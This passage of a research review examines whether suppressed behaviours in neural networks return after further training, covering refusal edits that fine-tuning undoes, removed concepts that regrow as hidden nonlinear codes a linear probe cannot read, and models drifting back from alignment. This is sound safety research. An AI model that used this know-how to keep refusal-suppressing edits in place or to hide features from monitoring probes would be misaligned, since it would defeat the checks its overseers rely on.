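score = (size of effect with main heads removed) − (size of effect with main heads in place)

An idle backup has no effect at first and a large one later, so it scores highly. A head scores zero if it never matters or matters equally in both conditions. Ranking heads by this score separated the known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.665, and Gong and colleagues prove that no such method can always tell an idle backup from a useless component. Only 8 of the 141 candidate heads were backups, though, and with so few, AUROC can be high even when many of the top-ranked heads are not backups. Average precision, which penalizes those mistakes more heavily, was 0.557 for this method and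 0.098 for the best intact-model method.

Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads, matched to the main three in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. The ranking's AUROC for identifying the backups was then only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of this particular circuit and not to damage in general. When they removed the main three and held the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the preference for Mary fell sharply, which confirms that those heads compensate for the loss.

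A researcher could run the same test on a suppressed network before training it further. If rhymes later return through a component already on the list, training has strengthened an old backup. The method requires knowing the main mechanism first, which researchers don't in most recovery experiments.

### The edit stays and the behaviour returns

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of recovery without the original mechanism in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They took five instruction-following models with 3 to 14 billion weights and built one of two edits into each model's weights. One edit strengthened a direction associated with short answers, and the other removed or weakened a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned every edited model on ordinary data to see whether the edits would survive the kind of training that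 customers might do.

Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 general examples over 1,024 steps. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of these, or roughly 260, contained refusals, so the data only weakly contradicted the refusal edit. Little of it contradicted the brevity edit. They measured refusal on 100 harmful requests and brevity by the average number of tokens in answers to 300 open-ended questions. They also fine-tuned unedited copies of the models as a control.

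| Model | Refusal rate: original, edited, fine-tuned | Refusal rate of unedited model after fine-tuning | Answer length: original, edited, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97, 0.08, 0.63 | 0.99 | 82, 53, 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96, 0.01, 0.51 | 0.99 | 170, 85, 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98, 0.04, 0.45 | 0.96 | 130, 76, 64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99, 0.12, 0.86 | 0.98 | 31, 17, 27 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60, 0.04, 0.62 | 0.79 | 127, 72, 128 |
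| Mean | 0.90, 0.06, 0.61 | 0.94 | 108, 61, 69 |

Refusal fell from 0.90 to 0.06 and returned to 0.61. The recovery fraction averaged 69% across the five models. The three Llama models still gave short answers, but Qwen's answers regained most of their original length and SOLAR's regained all of it. A second kind of training, which rewarded answers that another model scored highly, left both edits almost intact, with refusal averaging 0.07 afterwards. That training used different data and settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

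Glass and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning had reversed the edit. Let *E* be the change the edit made to the weights, and *U* the change that fine-tuning made afterwards. The share of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is

reversal = −(*U*·*E*)/(*E*·*E*)

This is 1 if *U* is exactly −*E*, and 0 if the two changes are at right angles. Across 20 runs it averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. A related measure, the share of the original weight strength that returned along the edited direction, stayed below 2% in every run and had no significant correlation with how much of the behaviour returned (*r* = 0.23). Twenty runs are too few to exclude a moderate correlation, but the small size of both measures matters more. In SOLAR, refusal returned in full although fine-tuning had reversed less than 1% of the edit.

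The edit survived partly because fine-tuning changed the weights so little. In the refusal runs with supervised fine-tuning, the change along the edited direction was about 2% as large as the original weights along it. Even if all of that change had reversed the edit, it could have restored only about 2% of what was lost when an edit removed the direction completely. It is more surprising that such small changes brought refusal back. They are easier to reconcile with recruitment than with construction, since reconnecting an ability should take less change than building one.

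In the unedited control, fine-tuning did not raise refusal much on average, but four of the five models already refused at least 96% of the requests and had almost no room to rise. SOLAR, which had room, rose from 60% to 79% without any edit, so some of its apparent recovery may be ordinary learning from the refusals in the data. Glass and colleagues had no never-trained control to measure this learning. The brevity results are even harder to interpret, because the paper reports no unedited control for answer length under supervised fine-tuning.

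Glass and colleagues did not trace the new route, so they don't know which components restored refusal, or whether training recruited an existing circuit or built a new one. They suspect that refusal no longer depends on the old direction, but did not test this by removing the direction again. The old direction may still contribute, because fine-tuning changed the weights along it about 2.5 times as much as along a random direction, and later layers could still use any activity along it. The experiment shows only that a behaviour can return even when the edit that suppressed it is not reversed.

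### Neurons that take over a concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried to find where in a network a removed ability reappears. They used small language models that label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task. In DistilBERT, the F1 score, which combines the share of labels that are right with the share of names found, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two retraining passes through the data, it had recovered to 0.915.

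Before pruning, the last layer held 22% of the neurons that responded most strongly to place names. After retraining it held 9%, and a middle layer's share had grown from about 14% to 20%. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. One had reacted to "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred", and after retraining it also reacted to "Maltese", "Palestinian" and "Damascus". This looks like recruitment, though Lo and colleagues warn that the relation between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose. The ranking also only compares neurons, so some will always come top, and it doesn't test whether the model uses them. A stronger test would be to prune the new top neurons and see whether the labels disappear again.

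As a negative control, Lo and colleagues also pruned half the neurons of DistilGPT2 at random and retrained it in the same way, which further complicates the interpretation.

| Pruning in DistilGPT2 | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked highest for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| Neurons chosen at random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

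Random pruning did more damage than pruning the neurons that supposedly mattered most. Both networks then recovered and ended with higher scores than before pruning, which suggests that the original model had not finished learning the task. The randomly pruned network recovered more slowly, which Lo and colleagues take as a sign that fast recovery is specific to concept neurons, but it had also lost more than four times as much performance, so it had more to regain.

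Work on image recognition had already found that networks recover from random pruning. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) removed filters, the small pattern detectors in an image network, and fine-tuned the rest. When they removed 25% to 50% of the filters at random, the network recovered to the same performance as one pruned with the best available methods. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) reports that random choice was not much worse even at 75%. Both papers attribute the recovery to the plasticity of deep networks, meaning that the surviving filters can adapt to do the work of the missing ones. Random pruning is the control for experiments that prune the neurons thought to produce an ability. Since networks recover from random pruning too, recovery after targeted pruning does not show that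 the researcher chose the right neurons.

### Training with every known route blocked

If a network can recover by a new route, repeated suppression during training should force it to develop several. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used this effect to make refusal more robust. They found that losing a single direction was enough to make refusal collapse in standard models. Any other refusal-related features in those models did not work as backups.

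Their training has ten rounds. In each round they find a direction that currently controls refusal, then train the model to refuse harmful requests with that direction and all earlier ones cancelled. A second objective keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. For comparison, they also train a model with only the newest direction cancelled, which leaves the earlier ones available.

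They then cancelled all ten directions at once in Llama 3 8B. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0% to 1%, while in the comparison model it rose to 97%. Both models had several directions that could trigger refusal when added to the activity on harmless requests. In the comparison model, those directions evidently depended on one another or on some shared mechanism, since cancelling all of them disabled refusal. Finding many directions that can each produce a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the network has many independent ways to produce it.

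The original model stopped refusing when one direction was removed, so the later routes were not already working as backups. Training made them effective, possibly by linking refusal to an existing ability to recognise harmful requests, which would be partly recruitment. The model still refused 99% of the requests without the ten directions, so something outside them must also produce refusal. The last five directions were almost inactive on every kind of prompt tested. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced a nonlinear mechanism that a search for directions cannot find.

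### Why a removed concept grows back

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, give a mathematical account of how a new route forms. They analyse a network with two linear layers. The input *x* contains core features, which the researcher wants the network to use, and an unwanted feature *s*. The network computes

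*z* = *Wx*, *h* = *Pz*, *ŷ* = *w*·*h*

Here *W* is the first layer, *w* is the readout, and *P* is the projection that removes the direction along which the network originally represented *s*. *P* remains in place and unchanged throughout further training.

Let *W*ₛ be the column of *W* that multiplies *s*. It contributes (*Pw*)·*W*ₛ*s* to the output, so if δ = *ŷ* − *y* is the error on an example, the gradient of the squared error ½δ² with respect to *W*ₛ is δ*s*(*Pw*). Gradient descent moves against the average of this, which gives

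rate of change of *W*ₛ = −(*Pw*) × average(δ*s*)

The old representation of *s* stays frozen, as it does under any projection that keeps running. A new one forms along *Pw*, the direction through which the readout already receives the core features.

In one example, a network has two hidden units, the first carrying a core feature *c* and the second carrying *s*. The two features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct output is *y* = *c* + 2*s*, and the readout is *w* = (1, 2). Projecting out the second unit leaves *h* = (*c*, 0), so the output is *c* and the error δ is −2*s*. Since the average of δ*s* is −2 and *Pw* is (1, 0), *W*ₛ starts to change at a rate of (2, 0). After a time of 0.01, the first unit carries roughly *c* + 0.02*s*, so the output depends on *s* again.

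The old representation does not appear on the right-hand side of this equation. A twin network with the same first unit, the same readout from it and the same projection, but with a second unit that never learned anything about *s*, would regain the use of *s* at exactly the same speed. So in this model, recovery can be immediate and complete while the savings are zero. As in the grammar experiment, a control with random weights would exaggerate the savings.

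The equation also shows when the concept does not return. If the target in further training no longer depends on *s*, the average of δ*s* is zero, so training does not restore *s*. If the researcher freezes the first layer after a complete removal, no new representation can form either. Leaving some of *s* in place changes where the regrowth starts but has little effect on its speed.

The linear model makes a different prediction if the researcher builds the projection into the weights and then lets them train freely, as Glass and colleagues did. *P* no longer appears in the gradient, so *W*ₛ grows along the whole readout, at a rate of (4/2, 4) = (2, 4) in the example. Most of that growth is in the old direction, so training reverses the edit. Glass and colleagues observed almost no such regrowth. In the runs where they had removed the direction completely, the change along it had a cosine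 of only 0.071 with the original pattern of weights, whereas the linear model predicts 1. Most of their fine-tuning examples had nothing to do with refusal and would dilute any such alignment, but the linear model still doesn't explain how their networks recovered.

### When another feature can stand in

The example assumed that *c* and *s* were unrelated. If they are correlated, the network can recover in two ways at once, by rebuilding *s* or by relying more heavily on the core feature that resembles it. Fel and colleagues solve this case for a correlation of ρ, treating the learning speed μ as constant. After time *t*, the share of the original reliance on *s* that has returned is

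1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)*t*) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)*t*))

The first exponential decays quickly and the second slowly. With ρ = 0.95 and μ = 1, the network has recovered about 98% of its lost performance, measured by squared error, by *t* = 1.9. Its reliance on *s* is still only 53% of the original, and the core feature supplies the rest. Further training shifts the weight back, and by *t* = 60 about 97% of the reliance on *s* has returned. At ρ = 0 there is no substitute, so performance and reliance recover together.

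A researcher who stopped at *t* = 1.9 and looked only at performance would conclude that the old mechanism was almost fully restored. If she kept training, performance would hardly change, but the internal route that produces it would keep changing for a long time.

### From a new direction to a hidden code

Deeper networks have more places to rebuild *s*. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a shared stream of activity, and Fel and colleagues show that the signal to rebuild *s* reaches every block before the projection. Only the part of the last block's output that writes along the removed direction is certain to stay frozen. Blocks after the projection can write along that direction again, so one projection does not keep it clear in later layers.

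They tested this in a small residual network with one ReLU block before the projection and another after it. The task was to predict a partly random label from six core features and *s*. The best possible accuracy was 0.792 with *s* and 0.608 without it. With the projection fixed, a linear probe could read *s* perfectly from the projected activity within 100 steps, and accuracy was back at its maximum. Finding and removing the new direction then cut accuracy to between 0.42 and 0.56 during the first 1,000 steps, below the 0.608 possible without *s*. The new representation shared space with the core features, so removing it damaged them too.

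Fel and colleagues then recomputed and removed the direction every 20 steps, as a researcher might if the concept kept reappearing. For a few hundred steps, the network rebuilt *s* along a new direction each time. Removal then stopped working. In all five seeds, accuracy immediately after a removal rose to within 0.01 of the maximum between steps 600 and 800 and stayed there. Just before each new removal, the linear probe explained only 12% to 27% of the variation in *s*, but a small neural network trained as a probe explained about 95%.

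The network had begun to store *s* multiplied by core features. Suppose *c* and *s* are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The product *cs* equals *s* when *c* is 1 and −*s* when *c* is −1, so across all inputs it has no correlation with *s*. A linear probe therefore cannot read *s* from the product, and removal methods based on correlation will leave the product intact. But a later layer that also receives *c* can recover *s* by multiplying again, because *c* × *cs* = *s*.

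ReLU units produce such products without any special training. For any numbers *a* and *b*,

ReLU(*a* + *b*) − ReLU(*a* − *b*) = *b* + *ab*/max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

If *a* carries a core feature and *b* carries *s*, the projection can remove the first term and leave the second. In a separate run with one seed, a nonlinear probe could decode *s* almost perfectly right after the first removal, before the network had learned to use it. Further training strengthened the code and taught the next block to decode it, so this recovery was recruitment of an existing code, whereas the growth along *Pw* was construction of a new one. Recruitment was slower here because the code was of little use until the next block could decode it, and training put little pressure on that block to do so while the code was weak.

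When the researchers deleted the later block, leaving only a linear readout, the network could not recover, and its accuracy fell to chance because each new removal took away more of the core features. The point at which a network switches to the hidden code also depends on the experimental setup. In the one-seed run, which used somewhat different settings, recomputing the direction every 20 steps still led to a linear rebuild, and the network switched to the hidden code only at intervals of 10 steps or fewer.

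Larger models show signs of both routes. When Fel and colleagues trained language models to rely less on a direction associated with agreeing with the user, the AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly fitted linear probe still scored perfectly. In an image model that classified birds, a nonlinear probe could still read the background after LEACE was used to remove it, and linear probes could read it again within two layers. The remaining information was in how the activations varied together, not in their averages. This is what the product code would produce, though other nonlinear codes would produce the same pattern.

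## What the strength of suppression and the speed of recovery show

Few researchers can analyse a network's internals as thoroughly as Fel and colleagues did. Many have only the behaviour curve, which shows how far the behaviour fell and how quickly it recovered. A fall to almost zero followed by a fast, complete recovery seems to be better evidence of a hidden representation than a small drop followed by a partial recovery.

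If 10% of answers still rhyme when further training begins, that training may only be amplifying the remaining rhymes. This is less likely if suppression has reduced the rate to one in a million. A large recovery also allows a larger gap between the suppressed network and its never-trained control. But neither deep suppression nor a large recovery shows what remained inside the network, and each combination of suppression depth and recovery size has several explanations.

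| Suppression | Recovery | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | The representation survived behind a changed readout; training used another route; training taught the behaviour afresh |
| Strong | Weak | The representation is gone; it survives, but the readout has a long way to move back; the further training was too gentle or on unsuitable data; the intervention damaged the whole network |
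| Weak | Strong | The intervention removed little, so a small gain counts as a full return; the training would have raised any network's score |
| Weak | Weak | Backups carried the behaviour throughout; the little that was lost is really gone; the test is too coarse to register either change |

The five unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Ataee and Triantafillou tested cover all four rows. From top to bottom, they are the two RMU models, then the models unlearned with gradient ascent, direct preference optimisation and align-then-unlearn.

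### An intact feature can return more slowly than an erased one

A calculation with two very small networks shows why the speed of recovery does not settle which explanation is right. Each network outputs one logit *z* and answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so a logit of 1 gives a probability of 73%. Both networks train on a single example, which contains the feature and has "yes" as its right answer. The logistic loss on this example is ln(1 + e^(−*z*)), and it pushes *z* upwards with strength 1/(1 + e^*z*). Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and at learning rate 1 each weight moves at a speed equal to the size of its gradient.

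Network A still has its feature. Its logit is *uv* + *b*, where the feature weights *u* and *v* are both 2 and so contribute 4. Suppression has lowered the bias *b* until the logit is −*D*. If only the bias trains, then

rate of change of *z* = 1/(1 + e^*z*)

Rearranging gives (1 + e^*z*) d*z* = d*t*, and integrating from −*D* to 1 gives the time to reach a logit of 1:

*t* = *D* + 1 + e − e^(−*D*)

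This is 8.7 for *D* = 5 and 13.7 for *D* = 10.

Network B has lost the feature. Its logit is *uv*, with both weights at 0.01 and no bias, so *z* starts at 0.0001. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny, so learning starts slowly:

rate of change of *z* = 2*z*/(1 + e^*z*)

While *z* is small, this is roughly *z*, so *z* grows exponentially. Growing by a factor of 10,000 at that rate would take a time of ln(10,000), or about 9.2. Growth slows slightly towards the end, so the total is about 9.9.

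Network A therefore recovers faster than B relearns when *D* is 5, and more slowly when *D* is 10. The two take the same time when *D* is about 6.2. When *D* is 10, a researcher who saw only the curves would conclude that A had lost its feature, though its weights are untouched.

If A's feature weights also train, the logit rises 1 + *u*² + *v*² times as fast, starting at nine times and increasing as the weights grow.

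| Network | What trains | Time for *D* = 5 | Time for *D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, feature intact | Bias only | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| A, feature intact | Bias and feature weights | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| B, feature erased | Feature weights | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Now the intact feature returns more than ten times as fast as the erased one is relearned, and doubling *D* makes little difference. But B's time depends on how thoroughly the feature was erased. B would take 5.3 with weights of 0.1 and 14.5 with weights of 0.001. With weights of zero, B would never relearn it, because each gradient would be zero. If B had a trainable bias, it would reach a logit of 1 in about 2.7, but mostly by raising the logit for every input, whether or not the feature was present. Comparing speeds is fair only if the researcher also checks that the returned behaviour is as selective as the original.

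The grammar network that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned behaved rather like network A with a growing *D*. The longer they trained it on the permitted rules, the more retraining it needed before it used deleted rules at nearly their original rate. This relearning time began to rise while a linear probe could still identify the symbols behind deleted rules almost perfectly. The loss on sequences built from deleted rules had already risen by then, and it kept climbing as the network made those rules less and less probable. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning was slower than learning from scratch.

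The choice of which weights to train also affects recovery in language models, though not always as the small example suggests. Yoon and colleagues compared ordinary relearning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA updates far fewer numbers, yet it restored forgotten answers faster and more completely after all three unlearning methods they tried. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of weights trained, because LoRA builds each change as a product of two matrices, so the same learning rate produces a different change in the weights.

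*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much longer relearning takes. The limit depends on the loss on the forgotten data and the condition number, which is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest, both taken at the suppressed weights. When the condition number is high, steps small enough for the steep directions make little progress along the flat ones. The proof assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks do not have. Neither the loss nor the condition number measures whether a representation survived, so even a perfect prediction of relearning time would not show whether one did.

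### The loss itself produces a strong early rebound

The push on the logit, 1/(1 + e^*z*), equals 1 minus the probability of the right answer. It is almost 1 at a logit of −10, 0.5 at 0 and about 0.05 at 3. Deep suppression therefore guarantees a strong initial push towards recovery, whatever internal structure remains. The same holds for each token a language model predicts. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives the gradient on a token's logit as the probability the model assigns to that token minus its probability in the training data.

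Suppose two networks have only a trainable bias, so neither can hold any feature. One starts at a logit of −10 and the other at 0. After training for a time of 2, the first network's logit has risen by 2.0 and the second's by 0.79. By this measure the suppressed network looks two and a half times as ready to recover, but its probability of a right answer is still only about one in 3,000.

The same process looks different when plotted as probability. With *D* = 10, a bias-only network takes 5.4 units of time to reach a probability of 1%, and another 5.6 to reach 50%. The curve stays nearly flat and then rises steeply, even though the logit rises fastest during the flat stretch. A sudden return in a plot of percentages is therefore not evidence that something inside the network has switched back on.

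With a squared-error loss, the gradient with respect to the output is proportional to the error. In a simple linear case, the error therefore takes the same number of steps to halve whatever its initial size, so mildly and severely suppressed behaviours recover the same fraction of their lost strength in the same number of steps. An experimenter who varied only the depth of suppression could mistake this equal recovery for a property of the stored behaviour.

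The ceiling on percentage scores makes recovery look more complete than it is. Suppose a network's logit for a behaviour was originally 10, suppression lowered it to −3, and further training raised it to 3. Its probability of showing the behaviour fell from nearly 100% to 5% and then rose to 95%, a recovery fraction of 0.95. In log-odds, the network regained only 6 of the 13 units it had lost, a fraction of 0.46. A control that learned the behaviour only moderately well would also score 95%, because there is little room above that on a percentage scale.

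A small initial drop in accuracy inflates the recovery fraction, because almost any further training helps a little. If an intervention lowers accuracy from 60% to 55%, and further training would add 3 points to any network, the recovery fraction is 3/5, or 0.6. If the intervention had lowered accuracy to 5%, the same 3 points would give 3/55, or 0.05. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 55% can shift by about 2 points through chance alone, which would change the first fraction by 0.4 but barely affect the second.

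### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat fast recovery as a general property of language models. Developers pretrain a model on an enormous amount of general text, then use a much smaller dataset to align it, which means training it to behave as they intend. Ji and colleagues argue that further training pulls the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, like a spring, and they call this tendency elasticity.

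The theoretical argument treats the model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model gives probability *p* can be stored in −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes three bits, and a model with lower loss produces shorter files. Suppose a model of limited size compresses a large pretraining dataset, an alignment dataset *k* times smaller and a very small third dataset. As the third dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes about *k* times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. In the spring comparison, dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the same force stretches the alignment spring much more than the pretraining spring.

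The argument has serious gaps. It models training on all three datasets mixed together, but in fine-tuning the pretraining data are absent and contribute no gradient. It also assumes that the probabilities of texts in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts have much of the probability. Ji and colleagues call this assumption their main theoretical limitation. The sign of the result also conflicts with their interpretation. They define the normalised compression rate as a constant minus the length of the compressed text, so a higher rate means better compression. Their theorem has this rate rising for both datasets, but they interpret the rise as damage.

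The first experiment tests resistance, the claim that a pretrained model is easier to move back to an earlier state than forward to a later one. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new questions, then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers and vice versa. The loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons. The largest gap was 0.227 backward against 0.323 forward, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

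A lower loss when training a model back toward an earlier checkpoint does not necessarily mean that this direction is easier. The loss on text written by another model depends partly on how unpredictable that text is, and training cannot remove this part. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, the backward loss would be lower even if both directions were equally hard. Subtracting each checkpoint's own loss on the answers it wrote would remove that difference.

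The second experiment uses film reviews to test rebound. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They gave each model the first few tokens of a review and had a classifier judge whether the continuation was positive. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster after a few negative reviews and ended lower. The decline slowed over time, which the researchers attribute to the models having nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour. An experiment with safe and unsafe conversations gave the same pattern.

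Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the rebound was steeper in the larger ones, and it also appeared in a model with 72 billion weights. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text, across a range from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. Training on negative reviews first reversed the direction of the rebound. With positive reviews first, the rebound also appeared when the second round used direct preference optimisation instead of ordinary fine-tuning.

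### What else could explain the rebound

Steep early falls are expected from the loss, because a model that almost always continues a review positively predicts negative reviews badly and so receives a large gradient. The second round of training also directly rewards the opposite behaviour, so a model that learns from it will lose the old behaviour whether or not there is a pull towards pretraining.

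These explanations do not account for the curves crossing. If the score alone determined how a model responded to further training, a model that started higher would fall to the other's starting score and then follow the same path a little later, so the curves could get closer but never cross. Longer positive training must therefore have changed something besides the score, though that change may be unrelated to pretraining.

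Huang and colleagues suggest what that might be. In their simplest case, a model outputs one token and each logit trains independently. Let *S* be the total probability of the wanted tokens, *q*₊ the way the model divides that probability among them, *q*₋ the same for unwanted tokens and *p* the distribution in the training data. One small training step with learning rate η then changes *S* by

η*S*(1 − *S*) × [(*q*₊ − *q*₋)·*p* − *S*Σ*q*₊² + (1 − *S*)Σ*q*₋²]

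Only the first term in the brackets depends on the data. Each sum of squares measures how concentrated the model's probability is. It equals 1 if the model puts all its probability on one token and 0.1 if it divides it evenly among ten.

Suppose *S* is 0.9, the model spreads the unwanted probability over 100 tokens, and the training data contain only tokens the model almost never produces. The first term is then close to zero. The bracket is −0.9 + 0.001, or about −0.9, if the model has a single wanted token, and −0.09 + 0.001, or about −0.09, if it has ten equally likely ones. The narrow behaviour, with one wanted token, therefore fades about ten times as fast on data that do not oppose it.

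Pretraining plays no part in this simple case. The two data-independent terms arise because the loss pushes down each output in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. They cancel at the score where the two narrowness terms balance, which may differ from the model's original score. Pretraining does matter in a real model, because it shapes how a step on one token affects the others.

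Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrow training data with four sets of refusals to the same harmful requests, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets lost the behaviour faster when compared at equal scores. Since the sets covered the same requests, data volume cannot easily explain the difference. Narrower sets also led to faster loss when the second round of training used Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that the researchers treated as unrelated. However, every model had already trained on Alpaca as a warm-up, so this round returned them to data they had seen before.

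They also repeated the film-review experiment in three newer models, with three seeds. Scores returned quickly to their starting level however long the first round of training had lasted. To look for traces of that round, the researchers took checkpoints whose score had returned to its original value and trained them again on the first kind of review. Models with a longer first round relearned it faster. The traces were visible even before this third round. In one run of Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the positive reviews was −3.000 in the original model, −2.893 in a matched checkpoint that had received 128 steps of positive training and −2.874 in one that had received 1,024.

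This is evidence against the idea that the model returns fully to its earlier state, because the score returned but the probabilities did not. However, the second round also used film reviews, which could have made all reviews more probable. A model that trained longer in the first round may also have needed more negative reviews to bring its score back, so it saw more reviews in total. A control trained only on negative reviews would show how much of the remaining change in probabilities comes from the first round. The scores were also matched less exactly than the accepted difference of 0.005 suggests, because a score near 50% on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 0.016.

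A behaviour can be completely suppressed with only a small movement of the weights. Luo and colleagues found this when they added a pull towards the original weights that was strong enough to preserve the representation of deleted rules, and the network still stopped writing those rules. A longer first round usually moves the weights further from their starting point, which might be expected to slow recovery, but *Distance Is Not Enough* concludes that resistance to relearning depends on which weights move. The paper proposes a measure that detects changes to weights that matter for the forgotten data and little for the rest. This measure separates selective edits from changes spread across the network, but it ranks the methods that make spread-out changes poorly among themselves.

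Models can also drift by different amounts after training on equal volumes of harmless data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 everyday instructions, chosen for producing either large or moderate gradients. They measured how far each result was from its pretrained model using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. The large-gradient examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions than the moderate-gradient examples did (0.14 against 0.18 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.51 against 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B).

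Bach and colleagues interpret this as support for elasticity at the level of single examples, but their own analysis offers a simpler explanation. The large-gradient examples were mostly questions with very short answers, while the aligned models had learned to answer at length. Training on short answers would reverse this and make a model less like its aligned version, without any special pull from pretraining. Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, and found only modest correlations in the final layer (0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

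### Recovery before the material returns

All these rebounds follow a change in the training data. *Reawakening knowledge* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports a recovery that depends on the order of the data. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in sequence, for ten steps each, and went through the sequence five times. The loss on the first article fell while the model trained on it and rose as training moved on to others. During the second pass, this loss peaked at around the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had regained more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. The researchers call this anticipatory recovery.

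No training example combined two articles, and the articles had no systematic overlap in content. When the researchers shuffled the order on each pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until the model saw it again. From the second pass on, the average loss on an article just before training on it was also lower with the fixed order (1.03) than with shuffling (1.51).

Yang and colleagues reproduce the effect in a toy model with slow and fast weights. A slowly changing matrix *P* maps each article *x*ᵢ to a point *Px*ᵢ. A fast vector *w* jumps to the current article's point, and the loss is half the squared distance between *w* and *Px*ᵢ. When training moves from article 1 to article 2, *w* is still at article 1's point, so the update to *P* moves article 2's point towards it. For instance, if the two points are at 0 and 1 on a line, *x*₂ has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1,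 article 2's point moves to 0.9. After many passes through the sequence, the points of neighbouring articles lie close together and the whole sequence forms a ring. Training moves *w* around this ring, so *w* approaches article 1's point again near the end of the sequence.

Similarly, in the language models, training on one article lowered the loss on the articles just before and after it, and the changes in the weights traced a spiral that made one turn per pass through the articles. Recovery also required enough capacity. It rose sharply between 160 and 410 million weights, and in models trained from scratch it was noticeable only with at least 8 layers and activations of at least 512 numbers. The toy model does not explain why the effect is strongest in language models.

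The researchers measured the effect with a recovery score, the share of what the model forgets about an article in one pass that it regains before the article returns. If the loss on an article is 1.0 after training on it, peaks at 2.0 and falls to 1.5 just before the article returns, the score is 0.5. They warn that the score can be misleading for a network with random weights, because such a network has learned so little that training on any article improves its predictions for all the others. Its loss then falls throughout the pass, which produces a high score although the network has forgotten nothing.

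The recovery in the fixed-order experiment shows that the weights held information about the articles, since that information could not have come from the neighbouring articles. But the amount of recovery depended on the order of the articles as well as on that information. The shuffled model trained on the same articles for the same number of steps, and its loss on each article did not recover before that article returned.

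## What it shows when a suppressed behaviour does not return

The language model trained on news articles in shuffled order never improved on an article before being trained on it again, but that hardly shows that its weights had lost the article. Likewise, when a suppressed behaviour does not return, a researcher can conclude that the intervention deleted it only by assuming that the training would have brought it back if anything had been left. Deeb and Roger tested this assumption by building a model in which they knew the facts had survived, and their method recovered them. Few experiments include such a check.

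The premise fails most simply when the further training is too short or its learning rate is too low, so researchers test a range of values for both. It can also fail when the training is long and the learning rate is high.

### Training that cannot reach the behaviour

In the rhyming example, nothing in the cookery recipes rewards rhyming, so any return would be a side effect. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found such a side effect in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They made image classifiers unlearn particular training examples, which left accuracy on them at around 50%. When they then fine-tuned the classifiers only on the kept examples, accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50% on them, so the recovered accuracy must have come from information left in the unlearned classifiers' weights. Had the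 unlearned classifiers stayed at 50% too, the cause might have been deletion, or just that the kept examples had too little in common with the forgotten ones.

Reinforcement learning has a stricter limit. The model writes its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely, so training can only strengthen what the model already produces. Suppose the rhyming model, after suppression, rhymes in one answer in a million, and a researcher now rewards rhymes. The chance that 10,000 sampled answers include even one rhyme is about 1%. Fine-tuning on twenty written-out rhymes avoids this problem because the researcher supplies the rhymes.

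A common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO makes the limit explicit. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

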